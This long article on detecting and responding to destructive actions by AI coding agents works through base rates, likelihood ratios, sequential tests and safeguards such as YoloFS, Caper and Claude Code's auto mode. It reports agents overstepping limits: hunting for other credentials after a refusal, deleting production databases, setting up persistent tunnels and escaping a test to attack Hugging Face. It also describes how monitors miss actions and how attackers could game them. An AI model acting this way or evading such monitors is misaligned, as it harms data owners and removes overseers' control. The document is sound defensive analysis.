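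Axelsson concedes that his probabilities are subjective and that he chose the size of an event himself. That choice matters for agents too. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of tool calls can wrongly flag far more than 1% of sessions. In a session of 25 calls, the median in *TraceLab*, it would raise at least one false alarm 22% of the time if its errors were independent.

The same problem appears in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which tested monitors on agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. One setting caught 63.2% of the failed runs and was meant to flag 10% of the successful ones. About 98% of its flags were right, largely because 87% of the runs had failed. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that with the same error rates, only 25% of flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.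 They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review and setting the threshold by how many alerts people can handle.

Most of those failures were unfinished tasks, which are far more common than deleted databases. If a monitor for destructive sessions had the same error rates, and 1 session in 10,000 was destructive, only about 1 in 1,600 of its flags would identify a destructive session.

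### Three signals in 100,000 invented sessions

Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and 10 of them end in a destructive action. All the figures in this example are invented, but 10 is within the range that OpenAI's simulation would imply if its rates are shares of sessions, which is 3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company looks for three signals, and each row of the table includes only sessions that also showed the signals in the rows above.

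| Signal | Share of destructive / other sessions with it | Likelihood ratio | Sessions left, destructive / other | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10 / 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Broad search of files | 90% / 60% | 1.5 | 9 / 59,994 | 0.015% |
| Reads a credential outside its scope | 50% / 1% | 50 | 4.5 / 600 | 0.74% |
| Uses that credential on production after a refusal | 40% / 0.1% | 400 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 75% |

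On average, ten of every 100,000 sessions are destructive. A broad search appears in nine of those ten, but also in almost 60,000 sessions where nothing goes wrong, so the chance of destruction after a broad search is about 1 in 6,700.

The credential read narrows the set of sessions far more, but over 99% of those left are still harmless. Destruction becomes more likely than not only when the agent uses the credential, and fewer than two of the ten destructive sessions show every signal up to that point. An agent like Replit's, which already had access to the production database, might never need to read another credential. The absence of these signals is therefore weak evidence that a session is safe.

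### When one signal makes another more likely

The 75% depends on multiplying the three ratios, which is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. For example, a harmless session with one signal must be no more likely than other harmless sessions to have another. Signals from agents are rarely independent, because a single refusal can lead to several suspicious steps in a harmless session, as with the Python download that Sophos recorded.

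Suppose the company checks the harmless sessions in which an agent had already read an out-of-scope credential, and finds that in 1% of them the agent went on to use the credential on production after a refusal. That is ten times the 0.1% in the table, so the last ratio falls from 400 to 40 and the chance of destruction from 75% to about 23%.

The true figure could be lower still, because an agent cannot use a credential it has not read. If the company measured the 0.1% across all 99,990 harmless sessions, it found about 100 cases, all of which must be among the roughly 1,000 harmless sessions with an out-of-scope read. That is 10% of them. Likewise, the four destructive sessions that used a credential must be among the five that read one, which is 80%. The ratio is then 80 ÷ 10 = 8, and the chance of destruction falls to 5.7%.

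So the same 0.1% can lead to an estimate of 75% or 6%, depending on which sessions the company counted. The safest method is to count how many destructive and how many harmless sessions contained all three signals, instead of multiplying a separate ratio for each signal. This is easy for harmless sessions because there are so many. There may be too few destructive sessions for a reliable count, which is why people multiply ratios.

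### The probability at which acting pays

Even a 6% chance may be high enough to act on. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × L × f > C

where p is the chance of destruction, L is the loss, f is the share of the loss that the action averts on average, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing by L × f gives the lowest probability that justifies the action: p > C ÷ (L × f).

Suppose a destructive session costs the company $100,000. A person can review a session for $50, and a review averts half the loss on average because it sometimes comes too late or misses the problem. A review is therefore worth its cost when the probability that the session is destructive exceeds 50 ÷ (100,000 × 0.5), or 0.1%. Halting the agent averts the whole loss but costs $2,000 in interrupted work, so its threshold is 2,000 ÷ 100,000, or 2%.

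| Signals seen | Chance of destruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 0.015% | Record it |
| Broad search and an out-of-scope credential read | 0.74% | Review the session |
| Both, then use of the credential on production after a refusal | 5.7% to 75% | Halt the agent |

The 2% threshold comes from comparing a halt with doing nothing, but a review is also available. Compared with a review, a halt costs $1,950 more and averts $50,000 more in losses if the session is destructive, so it is the better choice when the probability of a destructive session is above 3.9%. Even the lowest estimate in the last row is above 3.9%, so the company can decide to halt the agent without settling how dependent the signals are.

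Reviewing all 60,003 sessions with a broad search would cost about $3 million and avert $450,000 in losses. At 20 minutes per session, it would also take about 20,000 hours, which is unrealistic. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which analysts needed 10 to 40 minutes per alert. Reviewing only the 604 sessions that also had an out-of-scope read would take about 200 hours, cost $30,000 and avert $225,000 in losses.

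False alarms also make people stop paying attention, an effect the $50 leaves out. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, and thinks most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. According to Hassan and colleagues, staff at the retailer Target failed to react in time to alerts about the 2013 theft of 40 million card records because similar alerts were common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) raises the same concern about safety monitors for agents.

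When reviewers lose attention, f, the share of the loss that a review averts, falls and the threshold rises. If tired reviewers avert only a tenth of the loss instead of half, a $50 review is worthwhile only when the chance of a destructive action is at least 0.5%. The 604 sessions would still qualify, but only narrowly. A company that reviews broad searches therefore wastes money and also makes its useful reviews less effective.

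### Adding up evidence as a session continues

A monitor can wait for more signals before deciding whether to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes detection useless, and proposes rules for when to wait. The statistician Abraham Wald had already developed the sequential test, a general method for deciding when to stop waiting. The monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and compares the running product with two limits. It concludes that the behaviour is harmful if the product is above the upper limit and harmless if it is below the lower one, and keeps watching if it is in between.

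Jung, Paxson and colleagues used Wald's sequential probability ratio test to detect outside computers scanning a network (*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, 2004). A scanner does not know which addresses are in use, so most of its connection attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that a legitimate visitor's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the computer is a scanner by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each success divides them by 4.

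The test was designed to catch 99% of scanners and wrongly flag no more than 1% of legitimate visitors. Wald's approximation puts the upper limit at 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 and the lower limit at 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99. Three failures in a row give a total of 64, which is below the upper limit. A fourth raises it to 256, so the test reports a scanner. Each success cancels one failure.

On one day of records from a research laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing system had flagged. It needed about 4 addresses per scanner on average, compared with about 21 for the existing system. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers (1.2%), and 29 of those 33 were web crawlers and proxies. A crawler does scan the site, just as an honest coding agent does search the disk.

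The laboratory automatically blocked scanners that its existing system detected. When the blocking failed, attackers usually broke into a machine within hours, compared with days or weeks when it worked. Reconnaissance was evidently worth acting on there, though an agent's searching usually isn't.

The base rate is part of the answer. Among the outside computers with enough activity to judge, 14,103 were known or suspected to be malicious and only 2,811 were benign, and 99.8% of the test's flags were right. With the same error rates and 1 malicious computer in 10,000, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. Blocking an outside computer is also much less disruptive than stopping an agent in the middle of its work. The 99.8% figure may also overstate the test's accuracy, because Jung and colleagues labelled many of the suspected scanners by their share of failed connections, which the test also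 measures. They call their own argument "nearly circular".

Wald's limits do not include a base rate or a cost, so a company would have to work out its own limits. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the running total has to reach 10 to raise the probability to the 0.1% that justifies a review, and about 400 to raise it to the 3.9% at which a halt is better than a review.

These limits would be easy to misuse by counting repeated searches as new evidence. If each broad search multiplied the total by 1.5, six searches would trigger a review and fifteen would stop the agent. But an agent that searches broadly once, perhaps because the project is large, will probably do so again, and the later searches add almost no information. Jung and colleagues avoided some repetition by counting only the first attempt to reach each address. They also warn that multiplying in this way is invalid if one outcome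 affects the next, and that streaks of similar outcomes make the test reach a decision sooner. A monitor for agents could count each kind of signal once per session, so that fifteen broad searches would multiply the total by only 1.5.

The test also takes longer when harmful and harmless behaviour are more alike. If scanners' connections succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the expected number of attempts before detection rises from 5.4 to 11.8. Alsaleh and van Oorschot's *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* examines networks where machines and services come and go, which could make failed connections more common among legitimate visitors too. A scanner can also lower its total by connecting to servers it knows are running. An agent following an attacker's instructions could do the same with harmless steps if the monitor gave credit for them.

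### Ranking alerts by what led to them

Two similar signals can deserve different responses because of what came before and after them. In a simulated attack described by Hassan and colleagues, an office worker downloads malware, which connects to other machines on the network. When her computer slows down, a support technician runs a diagnostic tool that lists processes and network settings and then connects to another machine. The security software raises similar alerts for the malware's connections and the tool's, but only the malware's connections follow a download from an unfamiliar website and precede the encryption of files.

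Their system, NoDoze, reconstructs such chains from operating-system records. For each link, it looks up how often the same program has done the same thing to the same target before. If a program has written to network addresses 200 times and 2 of those were to this address, the link gets 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. NoDoze multiplies the values of all the links, together with weights for the programs and files involved, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the chain's score. It also corrects for length, since longer chains would otherwise look more suspicious. A single link that has never occurred before gives a chain a very high score.

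Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from 191 computers over five days. Fifty came from attacks they had staged, and the other 314 were false alarms. With a cutoff that kept all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones, raising the share of real alerts from 14% to about 50%.

Passing this cutoff had a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 16, or a little over 6. If a similar ranking worked equally well on the 604 sessions in the invented example, it would leave about 100 sessions, and the chance of destruction in each would rise from 0.74% to about 4.5%. The ranking might do worse, since Hassan and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same alerts they tested it on.

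NoDoze is also better suited to intrusions than to accidents. It ranks only alerts that other software has raised, and it relies on a real attack including at least one unusual event. An agent that mistakes production for staging and deletes a database with its usual account may not produce an unusual event, whereas a careful agent checking the backups for the first time would.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* proposes learning what false alarms look like from sessions that a monitor has confidently classed as safe. Safety monitors tend to flag a session when in doubt, so the sessions they confidently pass are reliable examples of safe behavior. But these sessions may differ from false alarms, which the monitor flagged as suspicious.

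Methods that reconstruct chains of events also take time, and *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that they can need over a minute per alert. At one minute each, a single process could handle at most 1,440 alerts a day. It would need less than a day for the 604 sessions with a credential read, but about six weeks for the 60,003 with a broad search.

### When a weak or single signal is enough

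A very large loss can justify acting on very little evidence, because the review threshold falls as the loss grows. A broad search alone justifies a $50 review once the loss exceeds about $670,000. In the invented example, a session without a broad search has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being destructive, which justifies the same review once the loss exceeds $4 million. Between those amounts, it makes sense to review only the sessions with a broad search, if the company can find enough reviewers.

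If the possible loss is above $4 million, every session is worth reviewing, whether or not the agent has searched for anything. At $100 million, even halting every session at $2,000 each would be better than letting them run unwatched. An agent can't be useful if every session is halted, so a company in this position would do better to take away the agent's ability to cause the loss, for example by keeping it off the production system.

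The same reasoning supports stopping OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June. The port sweep alone may have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the agents' message board must have had a much higher one. Pausing a test also does little harm compared with the damage that escaped agents can do, so the responders did not need to think an intrusion was likely before stopping the test.

Some events are so rare in harmless sessions that a single occurrence deserves an alert. One is an attempt to log in with a decoy key that no task uses. If 20% of destructive sessions and 1 in 10,000 harmless ones included such an attempt, the ratio would be 2,000 and the chance of destruction about 17%. Opening the decoy file without trying the key would count for much less.

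### An unknown and changing base rate

Nobody has published a reliable base rate for destructive actions by agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none outside OpenAI's tests triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million sessions, that is 1 moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. This is only a rough guide, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and an alert doesn't mean that an agent destroyed anything.

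The table shows how the invented example changes with the base rate. It keeps the same losses and costs, and uses the cautious ratio of 8 for the last signal.

| Base rate | Broad search | Also reads an out-of-scope credential | Also uses it on production after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0015%: record | 0.075%: record | 0.6%: review |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015%: record | 0.74%: review | 5.7%: halt |
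| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15%: review | 7.0%: halt | 38%: halt |

A tenfold error in the base rate changes the response to nearly every signal. If 1 session in 1,000 is destructive, even a broad search justifies a review, although at that rate reviewing a random session would already break even.

Using agents more does not by itself move a company from one row to another. Fishbein found that AI tools were behind a fast-growing share of security alerts, but wider use of agents could cause that even if the proportion of sessions that end badly stayed the same. A new model can change that proportion. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively about six times as often as GPT-5.5. If that difference carries over to real use, knowing which of the two models is running is better evidence of the danger than seeing a broad search, which has a ratio of only 1.5.

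The likelihood ratios are uncertain too, mainly because there are few destructive sessions to learn from. If five out of ten destructive sessions contained an out-of-scope credential read, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 81%. The chance of destruction after a broad search and such a read would then be between 0.3% and 1.2%. Anywhere in that range, the company should review the session but not halt it, so a very imprecise estimate is sometimes enough to choose the right response.

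Bad sessions also come in groups, which an average base rate can hide. SecurityBrief New Zealand's figures come from a March 2026 disclosure. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face. Before the first agent broke out, a low base rate may have been reasonable for each session. Once responders knew that one had broken out, they had good reason to use a much higher rate for every other session in the same test.

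## From a lead to a decision

To follow up a lead, an investigator finds out what the user asked for, whether the agent went beyond it and what the agent could now destroy. Depending on the answers, the investigator closes the lead, puts it on hold or escalates it to an alert. Some leads stay unresolved even with days of records, such as the tunnels on a Mac in Elastic's case. Even a good investigation is too slow to stop a deletion that takes seconds. A lead is therefore most useful if it triggers a safeguard when the agent tries to delete something, for example requiring confirmation or saving a copy first.

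### Questions about a lead

Suppose a monitor records that an agent searched a home directory and opened a script containing a token. An analyst can close the lead by writing down an explanation and letting the session continue. If a fact is missing, the analyst can hold the lead, which lets the agent keep working but blocks it from deleting anything or using new credentials. The analyst can also escalate the lead by treating it as an alert and stopping the agent, revoking the token, or both.

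| Question | Answer that helps close it | Answer that holds it | Answer that escalates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent or a person run the command? | An agent in a known session | The process lineage is incomplete | Neither the developer nor a known session accounts for it |
| What was the task? | It required this search | The instruction is missing or vague | It had nothing to do with this search |
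| Did the search leave its scope? | No | It left the project folder for a plausible reason | It entered a place the user had ruled out |
| Did a refusal come first? | No, or the agent reported it and stopped | The agent then looked for the program's usual key | The agent then looked for any key that works |
| Did the agent find and use credentials? | Only the task's own | It found others but has not used them | It used others |
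| What can it now destroy? | Its own test data | Nobody knows what its key permits | Production data or backups |
| Can someone restore the data? | Yes, from a separate backup that someone has tested | A backup exists, but nobody has tested it | There is no separate copy |

The size of the loss depends on what the agent can destroy and whether anyone can restore it. The other answers affect how likely the loss is. Access to production alone is therefore not a reason to escalate, since the company may have granted it on purpose, but it becomes one when the agent has also used a key its task did not provide. If a key works in production and nobody knows whether backups could restore the data, the analyst should suspend the key before asking the remaining questions.

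The explanation has to account for everything the analyst has seen. At OpenAI on 27 June, the hacking test explained the port sweep but not the message board.

A vague instruction may explain why an agent ran a search but not what it did next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and then issued a command to delete a group of them. Listing them was a sensible first step, but the user may have wanted to remove only the local copies.

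An agent leaving the project folder is weaker evidence of a coming destructive action than it seems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary programs read settings outside the project and that package managers write to shared folders. But the paper also analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including one in which a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory. Of the reports with actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved harm outside the project.

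The owner of a credential often matters more than the command that reads it. Elastic describes two uses of Keychain, the Mac password store. In one, a command prints Claude Code's own login token in plain text, which is documented behaviour. In the other, an agent in Cursor tried to extract Keychain's decrypted contents and pick out tokens for other services, and Elastic's software blocked it. A rule that flagged any use of Keychain would treat both cases the same.

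To learn what someone could destroy with a key, the analyst has to check its permissions with the service that issued it, because even the key's owner may not know them, as happened at PocketOS. The analyst also has to check whether the data can be restored. Zhong and colleagues found that, among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

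### Four days of records from a Mac

Two searches through Elastic's records led to the same Mac on 23 July 2026. One began with a web domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, and the other with several related alerts, including one about an AI tool installing something that would keep running after the session. The Mac had already produced other warnings that week.

| Date | What the records contain | A harmless explanation |
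|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Malware alerts about VPN and tunnel programs, and alerts about Discovery | Commercial VPN programs can trigger malware alerts |
| 21 July | A Python script contacts an analytics service, and the utility `cat` touches Claude's memory file for a project | The script appears to fetch data, and the agent may be updating its own notes |
| 22 July | A jump in records of AI tools starting other programs | Coding agents start programs such as `git status` all day |
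| 23 July | Logins through public addresses, tunnels, background services and process searches | A developer is running a private dashboard remotely |

On 23 July, Claude Code was running with a flag that lets it skip permission requests. A shell it had started repeatedly requested a login page at a public address until the page responded, then sent a user name and password and downloaded a summary of spending. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which assigns a public web address to a program on the laptop when the program connects to the service. Anyone with that address can then reach the program without a change to the firewall.

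During the session, the agent started a second tunnel through Cloudflare and installed background services to keep the dashboard and tunnels running, including one that macOS started every 60 seconds to check on them. It also used `pgrep` to look for running programs by name.

The logins, tunnels and background services made the case serious. Elastic rates that process search as low severity on its own. Given the tunnels, it looked more like a check that the services were still running than a search for security software. The reconnaissance therefore added little evidence of an intrusion and, if anything, supported the innocent explanation.

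Elastic left open whether this was a developer managing a private dashboard or something worse. Requesting a page until it responds resembles malware contacting its controller, but a developer might do the same while waiting for a server to start. The script also printed a status word in Russian. This is poor evidence of an intruder because many developers speak Russian, although Elastic notes that it could seem to point to a particular culprit.

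The deadlock came from unanswered questions. Process lineage pointed to the agent, but Elastic's account doesn't include the user's instruction or a conversation with the developer. It also doesn't establish where the password came from or what someone could do with the dashboard. Asking the developer might have settled the matter in minutes, but the analyst would need to call or visit, because an intruder using the account could have answered a message.

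A company could act without choosing between the readings. An administration page open to the internet and a password visible in the list of running commands are risks either way. The analyst could close the tunnels and have the password changed while the question of intent is still open.

Elastic treats records of child processes, the programs an AI tool starts, as context until secrets, tunnels or persistence appear. The records help an analyst work out which agent was involved and when. Elastic recommends keeping alerts about those outcomes "loud", meaning that nobody should close them automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the program. Alerting on every child process would flood the team with routine commands such as `git status`, while ignoring everything a coding agent starts would hide the tunnels. Elastic doesn't report how often honest developers open tunnels, so a company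 with many web developers may need to tune even these alerts.

### When a deletion takes seconds

PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds, while an analyst needs minutes to review an alert. Hiring more analysts would not make review fast enough, so a lead has to change what the agent can do next before an analyst has judged it.

After an agent reads a key outside its scope, for instance, the company's systems could require a person to confirm any deletion in that session. They could also replace a broad key with one that works only in staging, delay deletions, or take a snapshot (a saved copy of the current state). Some of these measures cost so little that they are worth taking even without a lead. With the invented $100,000 loss used earlier, a ten-cent snapshot that averts 90% of the loss is worthwhile if the chance of destruction exceeds about 1 in 900,000. The invented base rate was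 1 in 10,000, so the company should take a snapshot in every session.

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, responded to the incident by delaying deletions. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after someone deleted them on its website, but it deleted them at once when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May, a week after the incident.

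Abdelwahab also explains that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment. The token Crane describes had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating it didn't make the choice clear. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because the project tokens he describes limit where an agent can act but not which actions it can take. One created to manage production domains might still have been able to delete production storage.

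He also writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, which may be why the loss seemed permanent at first. An analyst who relied on the website to judge whether the data could be restored would have reached the wrong conclusion.

A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes the deleted volume and emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. People quickly notice a missing production database but may not notice a missing backup. If an agent deletes a backup on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end before anyone returns on Monday.

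### Undoing hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets agents work quickly without changing the user's real files. It has three main functions:

1. It stages changes, which means keeping them in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real but cannot accept them itself.
2. It takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the list contains something unexpected.
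3. It asks the user before a program opens a file in an area the user hasn't allowed. Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so this check has to come first.

The researchers tested Claude Code with YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly caused damage. For example, a program that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. Claude noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks, but accepted it as part of the job in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it normal. The user could still reject the changes in all 3 tasks because YoloFS had not applied them to the real files.

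Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it decompiled the program first and asked the user before continuing. The extra reconnaissance made the agent safer in that task. With YoloFS, an agent can get much of the same information by running the command and looking at the result.

Zhong and colleagues also tried 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file.

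| Setup | Tasks completed | Average interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |

YoloFS never interrupted work inside the project, and it asked permission for outside files by location, so one answer could cover many different commands. The test program approved every request, so the results show that YoloFS prompts less often but not whether people would answer its prompts well. The projects with hidden damage also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file would be harder to spot in a list of thousands of changes.

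*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that doesn't rely on the agent to notice a problem. Caper saves the state of a container, runs the agent's command there with the network switched off, and records its effects. A separate language model compares those effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason. In one recorded case, the model blocked a script that was meant to check software dependencies but read a `.env` file of secrets and tried to contact outside servers.

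On 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. One of the six, YoloFS, stages changes so that a person can review them, and that review might have caught some of the damage. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Neither system can recall a request that has already reached an outside service. Caper's closed network prevents such requests, but it would also stop a legitimate script from checking backups in the cloud. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved addresses, such as package registries. That is safe for downloads, but an approved address that accepts deletion requests would again allow the kind of request that deleted PocketOS's data.

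### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code checks actions before they run, but it treats most searching as harmless. File reads and text searches with the built-in tools go through without a check, as do edits inside the project. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported at launch that the default settings also allowed read-only web requests.

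A language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow shell commands and file operations outside the project. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. It also doesn't see the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

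Searching for other access tokens counts as risky. Anthropic recorded an agent that met a login error and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode blocks this because those tokens might belong to a different task. After a block, it instructs the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user.

| Test in March 2026 | Size | Error rate |
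|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from employees' real use | 10,000 actions | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from real sessions in which the agent overstepped | 52 actions | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out allowed, all artificial | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An analyst has the same difficulty with a vague instruction. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test built around ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

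People also did badly in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through a coding task, 1,053 paid testers received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, so a developer looking after a production database would probably refuse more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

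The classifier was later given information about which files have changed before a command that could discard unsaved work in a project. This supplies some of the inspection that a careless agent skips. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, while `claude -p` sessions, which run without a user present, still start in manual mode.

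### Fatigue, lost work and surveillance

Confirmation requests become less useful when there are too many. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. These decisions differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that people may pay more attention to a few substantial questions. A confirmation request at the destructive step should therefore name the database and its backups, not just show the command.

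Wrong blocks waste working time. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, a session with 25 tool calls has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false block. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False blocks alone could affect about that many sessions, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped.

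Most blocks only force a retry, but a block during a long unattended run can waste much more time. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that his agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it had stopped for approval at 11 p.m., it would have lost six hours. Engineers there forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. This avoids overnight approval requests but also blocks legitimate uses of those commands.

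Investigating an agent also means looking at its user's work. Besides the password, Elastic's records from the Mac showed activity in Claude's notes about a project and words in what may have been the developer's language. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that letting employees build agent workflows without telemetry would be very dangerous. But developers who expect every odd search to prompt an investigation may move their work to an unmonitored computer. A company can limit the intrusion by opening only the session behind the lead, recording who viewed it and asking the developer before reading further.

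### What to do with closed leads

A closed lead can improve the baseline, the record of what is normal, if the analyst saves the reason along with the verdict. In the earlier invented example, 604 sessions contained a broad search and a credential read outside the agent's scope. Suppose 300 of them came from one approved backup script reading the same key file. If the team exempts that script's reads of that file, 304 sessions remain, and the chance of destruction in each doubles from 0.74% to about 1.5%. Reviewers then have half as many sessions to check, without missing any destructive ones.

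A broad exemption would be much riskier, because a team that ignored every Python program that opened a key file would also miss destructive sessions that worked through a script. Developers make this mistake with their own permissions. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing it to run interpreters such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules. YoloFS saves a user's decisions by file location and project, so an approval in one project doesn't carry over to another.

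A single closed lead is also weak evidence that a behavior is routine. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action, noting that "one approval isn't a pattern". A team could require several independent cases before changing a baseline, and review its exemptions whenever the model changes.

Unresolved leads need their own label. If Elastic's analysts had recorded the Mac as harmless because they could not prove an intrusion, the next agent to open a tunnel would have looked more normal, but recording the Mac as an attack would have been equally misleading.

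Closed leads don't reveal damage that no signal preceded. Anthropic also keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, and it built the 52-action test from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Other companies could start by checking, whenever someone restores a file or database, whether an agent caused the loss and what it had looked at beforehand. Over time, these checks would supply the destructive sessions missing from estimates of the base rate and likelihood ratios, including small losses that never become news.
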